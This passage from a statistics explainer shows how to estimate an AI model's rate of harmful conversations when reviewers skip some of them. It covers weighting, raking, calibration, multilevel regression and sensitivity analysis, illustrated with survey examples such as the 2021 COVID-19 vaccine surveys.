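The estimate rises because 20 of the 33 harmful conversations are personal, and reviewers skipped personal conversations most often. Each labelled personal conversation now represents itself and two skipped ones. The weights imply 49 harmful conversations among the 4,000 skipped, 40 of them personal. The example assumed that there were 62, so the estimate of 0.82% is below the true rate of 0.95%.

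### When post-stratification removes the bias

Post-stratification removes the bias if, within each group, reviewers label harmful and harmless conversations at the same average rate. *Non-probability samples*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, distinguishes this from a stricter condition, that everyone in a group has the same chance of responding. The stricter condition makes weighting work for every question in a survey. For a single question, it is enough that the chance of responding is uncorrelated with the answer within each group. Reviewers can therefore skip long conversations more often than short ones on the same topic without biasing the estimate, provided that length is unrelated to harm.

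If the condition fails, the labelled harm rate in a group is off by

covariance of harm and the chance of being labelled ÷ average chance of being labelled.

If the 13 harmful conversations that the weights miss are all personal, reviewers labelled 20 of 73 harmful personal conversations (27%) and 480 of 1,427 harmless ones (34%). This modest difference lowers the estimated personal harm rate from 4.9% to 4.0%, and the overall estimate by 0.13 points. Errors in different groups can cancel, but the developer cannot tell whether they do. Large American surveys of vaccine uptake stayed wrong after weighting because the people who answered differed from the rest of their groups.

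Narrower groups make the condition more plausible, because conversations that share a topic, language and length have fewer remaining differences. They can still differ greatly in harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which another model wrote 25 rewordings of harmful requests. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and grouping by logged topic or language would not separate those requests.

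### Raking to two totals

Suppose the developer also knows that 35% of conversations are in languages other than English. To post-stratify on topic and language together, the developer needs to know the size of every combination of the two, whereas raking requires only the separate totals. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published raking in 1940 for adjusting census tables, although J. Kruithof had used the same procedure for telephone traffic in 1937.

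The algorithm multiplies each group in one margin by the factor that makes its total correct, then does the same for the next margin. The second adjustment disturbs the first, so the algorithm repeats the adjustments until all the totals are correct. Here the general and technical topics form one group, and the targets per 10,000 conversations are 1,500 personal conversations and 3,500 in other languages.

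| Step | Personal, English | Personal, other | Non-personal, English | Non-personal, other | All personal | All other-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled counts | 420 | 80 | 4,300 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,280 |
| Match topic | 1,260 | 240 | 6,645 | 1,855 | 1,500 | 2,095 |
| Match language | 1,036 | 401 | 5,464 | 3,099 | 1,437 | 3,500 |
| Match topic again | 1,081 | 419 | 5,424 | 3,076 | 1,500 | 3,495 |
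| Match language again | 1,081 | 419 | 5,419 | 3,081 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The first step multiplies the personal counts by 1,500 ÷ 500 = 3 and the others by 8,500 ÷ 5,500 = 1.55. The second multiplies the English counts by 6,500 ÷ 7,905 = 0.82 and the other-language counts by 3,500 ÷ 2,095 = 1.67. After two rounds, both sets of totals match the known totals to the nearest conversation.

Dividing the last row by the first gives weights of 2.57 for personal conversations in English, 5.24 for personal ones in other languages, 1.26 for non-personal ones in English and 2.57 for non-personal ones in other languages. If these groups contain 15, 5, 9 and 4 of the 33 harmful conversations, in that order, the weighted count is 86 and the estimated harm rate is 0.86%. The five harmful personal conversations in other languages contribute 26 of the 86. Weighting by topic alone gives 0.80%.

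Stopping too early leaves some totals unmatched. After one round in the example, the personal total is still 63 short because the language totals were matched last. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting, warns that the result may depend on the order of the variables and that some variables may be under-corrected. In a two-way table with no empty cells, the order makes no difference once the algorithm has converged. Even so, practitioners often stop after two iterations, according to *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (Deville and Särndal, 1990).

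### What raking keeps, and when it goes wrong

Raking changes a table's totals but keeps its odds ratios, as *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine* (2013) explains. Among the labelled conversations on personal topics, there are 5.25 in English for every one in another language. On non-personal topics there are 3.58, so the odds ratio is 5.25 ÷ 3.58 = 1.47. After raking, the two figures are 2.58 and 1.76, and their ratio is still 1.47. The ratio stays the same because raking multiplies whole rows and columns by numbers that cancel when the ratio is calculated.

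Raking therefore assumes that topic and language are related among all conversations as they are among the labelled ones. A developer can check this, because it has the topic and language of every sampled conversation, including the skipped ones. Suppose the 10,000 sampled conversations divide as follows:

| Group | Sampled | After raking | Labelled harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, English | 900 | 1,081 | 3.57% |
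| Personal, other | 600 | 419 | 6.25% |
| Non-personal, English | 5,600 | 5,419 | 0.21% |
| Non-personal, other | 2,900 | 3,081 | 0.33% |

The real odds ratio is 0.78, not 1.47. This could happen if only a few reviewers read the other languages and hardly any of them handle personal conversations. Post-stratifying on all four groups gives 0.91%, so raking has missed 0.05 points. With two margins of two groups each, the size of this error is

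(raked share − true share of one cell) × (how much more language changes the harm rate in one topic than in the other).

In the example the first factor is 4.19% − 6.00% = −1.81%. The second is (6.25 − 3.57) − (0.33 − 0.21), or about 2.55 points. Their product is −0.05 points.

Raking thus needs everything that post-stratification needs, within every combination of topic and language, and one further condition. Either of these will do:

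- **The chance of being labelled is a topic factor times a language factor.** If reviewers label other-language conversations half as often as English ones, they must do so on every topic. The raked table then matches the real one.
- **Harm rates add up.** Language must raise the harm rate by the same number of percentage points on every topic. Errors in the raked table then cancel.

The second condition is unlikely to hold for rare harms. In the example, another language raises the harm rate by similar factors, 1.75 on personal topics and 1.6 on the rest, but by very different amounts, 2.7 and 0.1 percentage points. When risk varies this much between topics, a language effect that multiplies the rate cannot also add the same amount everywhere, so the estimate depends on how reviewers choose which conversations to skip. Little and Wu (1991) arrived at the first condition differently, showing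 in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins* that raking is the maximum likelihood method under one particular model of how the sampled population differs from the target.

The choice of method can change a result considerably. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, reweighted a Pew poll of 2,062 people from October 2016. Raking on eight traits put the Republican presidential vote at 42.5%, while post-stratifying on coarser versions of four traits put it at 47.5%. One well-known failure of state polls that year involved an interaction between education, race and region. Many pollsters had not adjusted for white voters without a college degree in the Midwest.

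A developer that can count the conversations in each combination of categories should post-stratify on those combinations if each has enough labels. Raking is useful when the totals come from separate systems or when some combinations have almost no labels.

Raking can also fail to converge when some combinations of categories contain no labelled conversations, because multiplying a zero by any weight leaves it at zero. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, gave a simple geometrical proof that the procedure converges, and discussed tables with zeros separately. Suppose a coding product handles 45% of traffic, technical topics make up 40%, and every labelled conversation from the coding product happens to be technical. Matching the product total would put at least 45% of the weight on technical conversations, but matching the topic total allows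 only 40%, so the algorithm alternates between the two without end.

Such conflicts become common with many variables because most combinations are sparse or empty, as *Bayes-raking* (2019) points out. *RAILS* (2025) studied weights for a volunteer health database. In its simulations, matching combinations of variables without suitable starting weights failed in over 99% of runs. Matching single variables worked best when there were no interactions.

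Some programs return weights even when the algorithm has not converged. The procedure in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), for example, stops after 50 iterations if it has not converged. A quick comparison of the weighted totals with the targets reveals the problem.

### Calibration

Post-stratification and raking are both special cases of calibration, which Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal set out in a 1992 article and in the 1990 report that preceded it. Calibration starts with a weight d for each labelled conversation, here 10,000 ÷ 6,000 = 1.67, and looks for new weights w that

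minimise Σ distance(w, d), subject to Σ w × x = the known totals.

In the second expression, x records a conversation's features. A feature can be 1 or 0, such as whether the conversation is personal, or a count, such as its number of turns. A developer could therefore match total turns as well as topic shares.

Different distances produce different methods:

- **A squared distance** gives weights of the form d × (1 + topic effect + language effect). It leads to the same estimate as a standard regression method. INSEE, the French statistics office, notes that this version is the quickest to compute but can produce negative weights. A harmful conversation with a negative weight would lower the estimated harm rate.
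- **An entropy distance** gives d × topic factor × language factor, which is raking. The weights stay positive but can become extremely large.
- **A bounded distance** keeps w ÷ d between two limits that the analyst chooses. Tight limits may leave no solution.

According to Deville and Särndal, Deming and Stephan confused two of these when they wrote down the equations for the squared distance and then proposed the raking algorithm, apparently thinking that it solved them.

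In the example, the confusion would have changed the estimated harm rate very little. Using the squared distance puts 334 conversations per 10,000 in the personal, other-language group, compared with 419 for raking, but the estimated harm rate only changes from 0.86% with raking to 0.84%. If topic is the only variable, every distance of this kind gives the same weights, and so the same estimate of 0.82%.

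Deville and Särndal proved that all these estimators have the same variance in large samples, which suggests choosing whichever gives sensible weights. Their proof assumes that everyone in the sample answers. Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jean-Claude Deville's contributions to survey theory and official statistics* that when some people do not answer, choosing a distance amounts to choosing a model of who responds. A wrong choice generally leaves bias, unless the answers are missing at random and depend linearly on the features. Deville also developed a variant for data missing not at random, but it needs further assumptions.

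### How much rests on twenty conversations

Weighting makes the estimate less biased but also less precise. The standard error of a post-stratified rate, the typical size of its random error, is the square root of

Σ share² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of labels.

| Topic | Share² | Rate × (1 − rate) | Labels | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.160 | 0.0010 | 3,000 | 3% |
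| General | 0.203 | 0.0040 | 2,500 | 15% |
| Personal | 0.023 | 0.0384 | 500 | 82% |

The weighted estimate has a random error of 0.145 percentage points, compared with 0.095 for the raw rate. Weighting is still worthwhile here because it reduces the typical total error, which combines random error and bias, from 0.41 points to about 0.19.

The usual shortcut, which relies on Leslie Kish's effective sample size, understates the standard error. Here the effective sample size is 10,000² ÷ 17,933 = 5,576, which treats weighting as equivalent to losing only 7% of the labels. A simple random sample of that size with a harm rate of 0.82% has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points.

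Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it treats all conversations as equally variable. But the variance of the harm label is about 38 times as high for personal conversations as for technical ones, and personal conversations also have the largest weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues' variance formula accounts for this by multiplying each squared weight by the variance of its group. By that formula, the 6,000 labels give as much precision as about 3,900 equally weighted ones. Kish's formula works well when harm rates hardly differ between groups, but in that case weighting has little effect on the estimate.

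Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 harmful personal conversations. Each adds 0.15 ÷ 500, or 0.03 percentage points, to the estimate. If the sample had by chance included 15 of them, the estimate would have been 0.67%, and with 25 it would have been 0.97%.

The ordinary 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from 0.54% to 1.10%. An exact method is safer with so few cases. One such method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses for rare harmful outputs. It includes every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For 20 harmful conversations in 500, it runs from about 2.5% to 6.1%. If the other two topics are held at their observed rates, the overall rate would then be between 0.59% and 1.14%.

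Extra labels help mainly in the personal topic. Labelling another 500 randomly chosen personal conversations would cut the standard error to 0.11 points, whereas labelling another 3,000 technical ones would leave it at 0.144. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily when failures are very rare, then correcting for the oversampling.

### Trimming large weights

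Survey analysts often cap the largest weights so that a few unusual respondents cannot dominate the result. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) mentions this trimming as one remedy for the very high weights that raking can produce. Trimming adds some bias but reduces random error.

Suppose the developer caps weights at 2.5, which is 1.5 times the average, and spreads the lost weight over the other conversations. Only personal conversations exceed the cap. Their weighted share falls from 15% to 12.5%. This lowers the estimate from 0.82% to 0.73%, undoing about a third of the correction. The standard error falls from 0.145 to 0.126 points. But even if the judgments are missing at random, so that 0.82% is right, the typical total error grows slightly, to 0.16 points. Against the true rate of 0.95%, the typical total error grows from 0.19 to 0.26 points.

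Trimming lowers the estimate here, whereas in an opinion poll it may move the result either way. This is because reviewers skip the riskiest conversations most often, so the ones they do label get the largest weights. A developer that trims should report the estimate with and without the cap. Bounded calibration is better where it is possible, since it limits the weights and still matches the totals. If topic is the only variable used, no limit below 3.0 can match the totals, because 500 labelled conversations have to represent 1,500.

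### Groups with no observed harm

If none of the 3,000 labelled technical conversations had been harmful, post-stratification would have given that topic a rate of zero and a standard error of zero, which would understate the uncertainty. Finding no harm in 3,000 labels is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%, which could add 0.04 percentage points to the total. If a group with 5% of the traffic had 50 labels and none were harmful, its rate could be as high as 5.8%. That could add 0.29 points, a third of the whole estimate.

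Williams and colleagues face zeros when they compare forecasts with outcomes as ratios. They use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the observed rate by

(harmful + ½) ÷ (labels + 1).

For 3,000 labels without harm, smoothing gives 0.017%, a reasonable guess. But smoothing many small groups and then combining them can inflate the overall estimate. Suppose a developer divides its 6,000 labels into 100 equal groups of 60, each with 1% of the traffic. Smoothing adds half a harmful conversation to every group, which adds 50 to the 33 that reviewers found. The estimate becomes 83 ÷ 6,100 = 1.36%, although only 0.55% of the labelled conversations were harmful. Merging groups avoids this but assumes that the merged groups have similar harm rates or that reviewers skip them equally often.

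### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

A compromise between separate groups and merged ones is multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP. It estimates the harm rate in every group with a model that borrows information from similar groups, then weights those estimates by the groups' known sizes:

estimate = Σ share of all conversations × modelled harm rate.

The last step is ordinary post-stratification. The model might predict harm from separate effects for topic, language and product, and pull each effect towards the average when few labels support it. In simplified form,

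modelled rate = (harmful + k × rate in similar groups) ÷ (labels + k),

where k is the number of labels that the similar groups are worth. Take personal conversations in a language with ten labels, one of them harmful. The observed rate is 10%. If similar groups have a rate of 4% and k is 100, the modelled rate is 5 ÷ 110 = 4.5%, and with no harmful conversation it would be 3.6%. A group with 40 harmful conversations in 400 labels also has an observed rate of 10%, but keeps most of it, at 8.8%.

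The best-known success of MRP is a poll of American Xbox users before the 2012 presidential election, which Bit by Bit describes. Men made up 93% of the participants but 47% of the electorate, and the raw answers predicted a strong victory for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided voters into 176,256 groups by traits such as age, state and previous vote, many of which had almost no participants. The weighted estimates came closer to the result than an aggregate of ordinary polls. But elections are an easy case because party and past vote predict the answer well and pollsters can check their methods against the result.

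The method also works when software has classified the items being counted. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated what share of web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. Their sample of 5.1 million pages included all of the most central websites, where such text is least common. They modelled the rate for each combination of language, text length, domain type and centrality, then weighted these rates by the number of pages in each combination. Their estimate for August 2026 was about 24%, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4% that also allows for errors by the AI detectors.

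MRP needs the size of every group. A developer that has only a separate total for each characteristic can estimate the sizes of the combinations from its sample and adjust them to fit the totals, as *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, outlines. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine a model with weights. Their weights match the separate totals exactly and the combinations approximately, and the model corrects for the remaining mismatch. The remaining bias depends on the mismatch multiplied by the model's errors, so it is small if either is small.

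But 33 harmful conversations are too few to estimate well how much harm rates vary between small groups, which determines k. For the group with one harmful conversation in ten labels, the estimated harm rate is 7.0% with a k of 10 and 4.1% with a k of 1,000. A developer using MRP for a rare harm should try several values of k and report how much the overall estimate changes.

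## Measuring how far the estimate moves if skipped conversations are worse

Post-stratification, raking and multilevel models all understate harm if reviewers avoid harmful conversations, and a developer can't tell from the labels alone by how much. The developer can still calculate what the harm rate would be if the skipped conversations were worse by a given amount, and how much worse they would have to be to change a decision. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

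### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose the developer assumes nothing about the 4,000 skipped conversations in the example. If all of them were harmless, the only harmful conversations in the sample would be the 33 that reviewers found, a rate of 0.33%. If all of them were harmful, there would be 4,033, a rate of 40.33%. The sample's true rate must lie between these two figures. Horowitz and Manski (1995) make the general point that missing answers usually prevent a single estimate unless the analyst adds untestable assumptions, but still allow bounds.

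The distance between the bounds equals the share of conversations skipped, here 40 percentage points, so a larger sample with the same skip rate would not bring them closer. Usage margins would not help either, because a topic's share of traffic doesn't show how many of its skipped conversations were harmful. Little and Gelman (1997), in *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, also allow for random sampling error, which moves the bounds in the example to about 0.24% and 41.1%. They think such bounds are often too wide to be useful. With a 70% response rate and 20% of respondents answering yes, the true share could be anything from 14% to 44%, however many people the survey reaches.

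For a rare harm, the lower bound is more useful than the upper bound. Apart from sampling error, at least 3,300 of the week's million conversations were harmful, regardless of how many skipped conversations were. The upper bound is implausible because it assumes that every skipped conversation was harmful, when reviewers found harm in only one of every 180 they labelled.

Manski's *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse* explores assumptions that are weaker than answers being missing at random but stronger than no assumption at all. For example, a developer might assume only that every harmful conversation had at least a 10% chance of being labelled. The 33 that reviewers found would then represent at most about 330, and the upper bound would fall from 40.33% to 3.3%. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2019) also build intervals on minimal assumptions about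 who ends up in a sample, and tighten them with population-level information.

Published margins of error usually leave out error from nonresponse. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, point out that pollsters measure and report only sampling error, although everyone knows that nonresponse matters. The interval of ±0.19 points around the raw harm rate also covers only sampling error, so it doesn't allow for the possibility that skipped conversations have a higher harm rate.

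### A multiplier for the skipped conversations

A simple way to narrow the bounds is to let the skipped conversations in each topic be d times as harmful as the labelled ones. At the labelled rates, the skipped conversations would include 1 harmful technical conversation, 8 general ones and 40 personal ones, or 49 in all. The estimate is therefore

(33 + 49 × d) ÷ 10,000 = 0.33% + 0.49% × d.

When d is 1, the judgments are missing at random and the formula gives the post-stratified estimate of 0.82%.

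| d | Harmful among skipped | Estimated harm rate | 95% interval | Harmful personal conversations skipped | Harmless personal conversations skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 22 | 0.55% | 0.36–0.74% | 47% | 67% |
| 1 | 49 | 0.82% | 0.54–1.10% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.37 | 67 | 1.00% | 0.65–1.35% | 73% | 66% |
| 2 | 98 | 1.31% | 0.85–1.77% | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 147 | 1.80% | 1.16–2.44% | 86% | 65% |

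The first row reproduces the raw rate, 0.55%. Anyone who reports that rate for all conversations in effect assumes that skipped conversations are harmful less than half as often as labelled ones on the same topic. Few people who have watched reviewers work would defend that assumption.

The third row is a tipping point. Suppose the developer has promised to withdraw the model if its harm rate exceeds 1%. The post-stratified estimate stays below that limit until d reaches (1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.49 = 1.37. The developer therefore only has to judge whether skipped conversations could plausibly be more than 37% worse than labelled ones on the same topic, without knowing d exactly. In the example, the true value is 62 ÷ 49 = 1.27, so the model narrowly meets the limit.

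That tipping point applies to the estimate itself and ignores sampling error. The upper end of the 95% interval reaches 1% when d is about 0.84, so even if the judgments were missing at random, 33 harmful conversations would be too few to show with confidence that the rate is below the limit. A developer should report both tipping points, because more labels would raise the second towards the first but would not change the first.

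The multiplier need not be the same for every topic. With separate values, the estimate is

0.33% + 0.01% × d(technical) + 0.08% × d(general) + 0.40% × d(personal).

If the missing-at-random assumption fails for only one topic, the estimate crosses 1% when d reaches 1.45 for personal conversations, 3.25 for general ones or 19 for technical ones. The developer can therefore focus on finding out why reviewers skip personal conversations.

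Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use a similar approach for credit scores. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it offers them a loan and they accept, so default data are missing for everyone else. They assume a limit on how far the default rate of applicants without loans can differ from that of borrowers with the same recorded features. In data from a large Australian bank, a credit score appears more accurate for higher-income applicants if such differences are ignored. They report the "breakdown" level, the smallest difference at which this gap in accuracy could disappear, so readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

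### The same assumption as odds of being skipped

*Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes two ways to model data that are missing not at random. A pattern-mixture model specifies how the missing values differ from the observed ones, as d does. A selection model specifies how the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. In the tutorial's example, the chance of a missing answer doubles with each drop of 0.1 in a patient's quality of life.

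For a yes-or-no label, converting one into the other is straightforward. If p is the labelled harm rate in a topic, then

odds of skipping a harmful conversation ÷ odds of skipping a harmless one = d × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − d × p).

When harm is rare, the ratio is almost equal to d. With d = 3, it is 3.0 for technical conversations and 3.3 for personal ones, where harm is more common.

The last two columns of the table show the same thing as percentages. For the estimate to reach 1%, reviewers would have to skip 73% of harmful personal conversations and 66% of harmless ones. In these terms, the tipping point looks alarmingly close. A supervisor would probably not notice a difference of seven percentage points, and it could arise without a deliberate policy of avoiding upsetting material.

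Who made the decisions affects which description is easier to reason about. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit differences in outcomes, because it can be hard to reason about how unrecorded information affected past decisions by judges, doctors or managers. A developer can do this more easily, since it employs the reviewers or writes their instructions, and can ask them why they close conversations.

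### Arguing for a range of d

Little and Gelman show why we can't avoid choosing a range by treating every possible value as equally likely. They describe nonresponse by comparing the response rates of people who would answer yes and people who would answer no. With a 70% response rate and 20% of respondents answering yes, flat probabilities for all the unknown quantities move the estimate from 20% to 27.8%. If the relative response rate may vary only within a fairly narrow range around equality, the estimate is 20.5%. Flat probabilities have a far larger effect when the outcome is rare. By the same calculation, they would move the raw harm rate in the running example from 0.55% to about 10%, because most of the values they allow describe very harmful skipped conversations.

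The reviewers' own records give a better starting point. Suppose they show that reviewers never opened 3,000 of the 4,000 skipped conversations because they had filled their daily quota, and closed the other 1,000 after reading some of the text. For the unopened ones, d should be close to 1 if the recorded features cover what the reviewer saw. If both groups have the same mix of topics, the overall value is

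d = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × d(closed after reading).

It reaches 1.37 when the conversations that reviewers closed are about 2.5 times as harmful as labelled ones. A difference that large is easy to believe for a harm such as encouragement of suicide, but not for something mundane such as a wrongly formatted citation.

Past cases with a known answer can also suggest a range. Little and Gelman compared seven CBS polls from the two weeks before the 1988 US presidential election with the results in 48 states. George Bush's supporters were about 15% more likely to respond than Michael Dukakis's, and weighting reduced that difference to about 6%. A developer can make a similar comparison if it had every sampled conversation labelled in some past week, or it can measure d directly by sending some of the skipped ones back for review.

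Figures from other fields are a weaker guide. In the Belgian health survey, nonrespondents appeared to be in poor health about 1.6 times as often as respondents. In Dahir's Somali test, responses that the AI judge declined to label were harmful about 1.4 times as often as the rest. Both ratios are above the tipping point of 1.37, but neither is a comparison within a single group. Each therefore partly reflects differences between groups, the kind of difference that weighting by topic or language would remove.

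Assigning reviewers at random can narrow the range of possible values for d without any extra labels. If a developer assigns personal conversations to reviewers at random, every reviewer's pile should contain about the same share of harmful ones. Rambachan and colleagues describe studies of judges that use the same idea. Suppose a thorough reviewer labels 190 of 200 conversations and finds 9 harmful. The harm rate in that pile is then between 4.5% and 9.5%, depending on how many of the 10 skipped conversations are harmful. If the same range holds for all personal conversations, d for that topic is between 1.2 and 3.1. Nine cases are too few to rely on, but a developer with several thorough reviewers can combine their piles.

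For some skipped conversations, the developer also has information that can partly substitute for the missing judgment. It may know whether a safety filter flagged the conversation, much as a lender may know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another loan. If the filter flags skipped personal conversations 1.3 times as often as labelled ones, that is evidence that d is above 1. The evidence is stronger the more closely the flags match the harm definition.

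### The proxy pattern-mixture model

The multiplier d is not linked to the features the developer has recorded. The statisticians Rebecca Andridge and Roderick Little introduced a method that uses those features to scale the departure from missing at random in *Proxy Pattern-Mixture Analysis for Survey Nonresponse* (2011). They extended it to yes-or-no outcomes in *Proxy Pattern-Mixture Analysis for a Binary Variable Subject to Nonresponse* (2020), prompted by an Ohio survey in which people with low incomes may have been more reluctant to report their income.

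The method first adds up the effects of topic, language, length and other recorded features into one score, the proxy. The analyst estimates these effects by fitting a probit regression to the labelled conversations. The regression uses the normal curve to turn the score into a probability of harm. The developer can calculate the proxy for skipped conversations too.

The model assumes that every conversation has a hidden level of harmfulness, and that reviewers would call the conversation harmful if this level is above zero. It also assumes that the proxy and the hidden level follow one joint normal distribution among labelled conversations and another among skipped ones. The developer can use the labels to estimate how strongly the two are correlated among labelled conversations, but has only the proxy for skipped ones.

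A sensitivity parameter called phi (φ) fills this gap. The chance of being labelled depends on a mixture of the proxy and the hidden level, with weights of 1 − φ and φ. At φ = 0 it depends only on the proxy, so the judgments are missing at random. At φ = 1 it depends only on the hidden level of harmfulness. The average hidden level among skipped conversations is then

labelled average + g × (difference in proxy means), where g = (φ + (1 − φ) × ρ) ÷ (φ × ρ + 1 − φ).

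Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the hidden level among labelled conversations, and the difference is in standard deviations of the proxy.

This worked example uses the labelled rate of 0.55% and three illustrative assumptions: a correlation of 0.4, a proxy mean 0.2 standard deviations higher among skipped conversations, and equal variances. If the hidden level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average must be −2.54 for 0.55% of the distribution to lie above zero.

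| φ | g | Shift | Average among skipped | Skipped harm rate | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −2.46 | 0.69% | 0.61% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | −2.34 | 0.96% | 0.71% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 | −2.04 | 2.05% | 1.15% |

The overall estimate in each row is 60% of the labelled rate plus 40% of the skipped rate. The skipped rate is 1.4 times its first-row value when φ = 0.5 and three times that value when φ = 1, so in this case the two values of φ correspond to d = 1.4 and d = 3.

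A stronger proxy narrows the range. With a correlation of 0.8, g would run only from 0.8 to 1.25. The range should be wide when the proxy is weak, because features that barely predict harm provide little information about whether the skipped conversations were harmful.

The method cannot detect bias when the proxy has the same average in both groups, because the shift is then zero for every φ. A zero shift is reassuring if the proxy is strong. If the proxy is weak, reviewers could be skipping harmful conversations for reasons that no recorded feature captures, and the proxy's average would hardly change. The direction of the correction also always follows the proxy. Suppose reviewers skip long personal conversations but take care to label any that look dangerous. The proxy will then raise the estimate, even though harmful conversations are the most likely to be labeled. A developer can represent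 that situation with a d below 1, but not with any φ between 0 and 1.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The best-known test of the method uses two very large American surveys that asked adults in early 2021 whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The US Census Bureau ran one, the Household Pulse Survey, and Facebook ran the other with Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group and the University of Maryland. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared both surveys, and a much smaller poll by Axios and Ipsos, with the number of first doses recorded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The response rates for the two large surveys come from *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (Andridge, 2023).

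| | Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | about 75,000 every two weeks | about 250,000 a week | about 1,000 per wave |
| People who responded | 6.6–7.8% | about 0.5–1.5% of those shown the invitation on a given day | about 50% of panel members |
| Main weighting variables | age, sex, education, race, state | age, gender, state | age, gender, education, race, region, income, often party |
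| Error in May 2021 after weighting | 14 points | 17 points | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys overestimated vaccination. Even if the CDC's count were off by 5%, their errors would still be at least 11 and 14 points. The Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

*When “Representative” Surveys Fail* (Andridge, 2024) shows that weighting moved both large surveys closer to the truth but did not remove the bias. Household Pulse was weighted by education and race, which were related to vaccination, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only Facebook's age and gender variables. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook's own survey in the same period, so most of Facebook's error came from who had answered. They suspect that people in rural areas and supporters of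 one party were underrepresented. Neither large survey recorded respondents' party or weighted by areas smaller than a state.

To explain how such large samples could be so wrong, the study uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = correlation between answering and the outcome × √((population − answers) ÷ answers) × standard deviation of the outcome.

The first factor measures how strongly vaccination was associated with answering. *Are We There Yet?* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, put it at only 0.008 for Delphi–Facebook in late April. But the population was about 250 million adults, and unequal weights reduced the 250,000 answers to the equivalent of roughly 170,000, so the second factor was about 38. With a standard deviation of about 0.5, the error comes to 0.008 × 38 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. A simple random sample of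 fewer than ten people would have been about as accurate.

In the running example, the correlation between being harmful and being labelled is −0.05, the second factor is √(4,000 ÷ 6,000) = 0.82, and the standard deviation of the harm label is 0.097. Multiplying the three gives the known error of −0.4 points. The 6,000 labels are about as accurate as 560 labels from a random sample with no skipping. Post-stratification brings the correlation to −0.015 and raises the equivalent random sample to about 2,500 labels.

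The population in Meng's formula depends on where the bias enters. Because the developer first drew a random sample, the population here is the 10,000 sampled conversations. If the developer had instead labelled 6,000 conversations that users chose to share, the population would be all one million and the second factor would be about 13. A correlation of +0.05 between harm and sharing would then make the estimated harm rate about 6 percentage points too high, an error several times the true rate. The random draw is therefore worth keeping, even if reviewers skip 40% of the sample.

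Calculating the correlation in Meng's formula requires the true rate, so researchers can use the formula to explain an error but not to detect one in advance. Andridge therefore tested whether the proxy pattern-mixture model could have revealed the bias at the time. She built the proxy from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, took population figures from a 2019 census survey, and treated all values of φ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

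The resulting 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in every wave of both surveys, whereas the surveys' own estimates agreed with it only in the first two waves of Household Pulse. The model's estimate of the direction of the bias was also correct every time. For Delphi–Facebook, the estimate at φ = 0.5 was close to the CDC figure in every wave. For Household Pulse, it was too low in the earlier waves, when the survey's error was still modest, and very close in the last two.

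This is good evidence that the method can signal trouble, though it succeeded in large part because its intervals were wide. The proxy's correlation with vaccination was only about 0.25 in January and rose to slightly above 0.5. When Andridge applied the same approach to vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count, the intervals averaged about 40 points for Household Pulse and 30 for Delphi–Facebook. The results suggested that the surveys had underestimated hesitancy by around 9 and 7 points respectively, but the intervals were also compatible with much smaller or larger errors.

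### Why rare harms are harder

A harm rate of 0.55% is far out in the tail of the normal curve, where the model's results depend heavily on the curve's exact shape. In the worked case, φ = 1 shifts the average hidden level among skipped conversations by half a standard deviation and raises their harm rate from 0.55% to 2.05%. If the hidden level followed a logistic curve with the same spread, the same shift would raise the rate only to 1.35%, and the overall estimate would be 0.87% instead of 1.15%. A developer cannot tell from 33 harmful conversations which curve is right. The choice of curve matters much less for an outcome near 50%, as vaccination was in April 2021. The same shift would raise a 50% rate to 69% with the normal curve and 71% with the logistic curve.

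The proxy may not be normal either. If the developer builds it from topic alone, it can take only three values, and most labelled conversations have one of the two lower ones. In the running example, the proxy mean is 0.69 standard deviations higher among skipped conversations, its variance is two thirds larger, and its correlation with the hidden level is about 0.35. With unequal variances, the model also changes the spread of the hidden level among skipped conversations, which puts more of them above zero:

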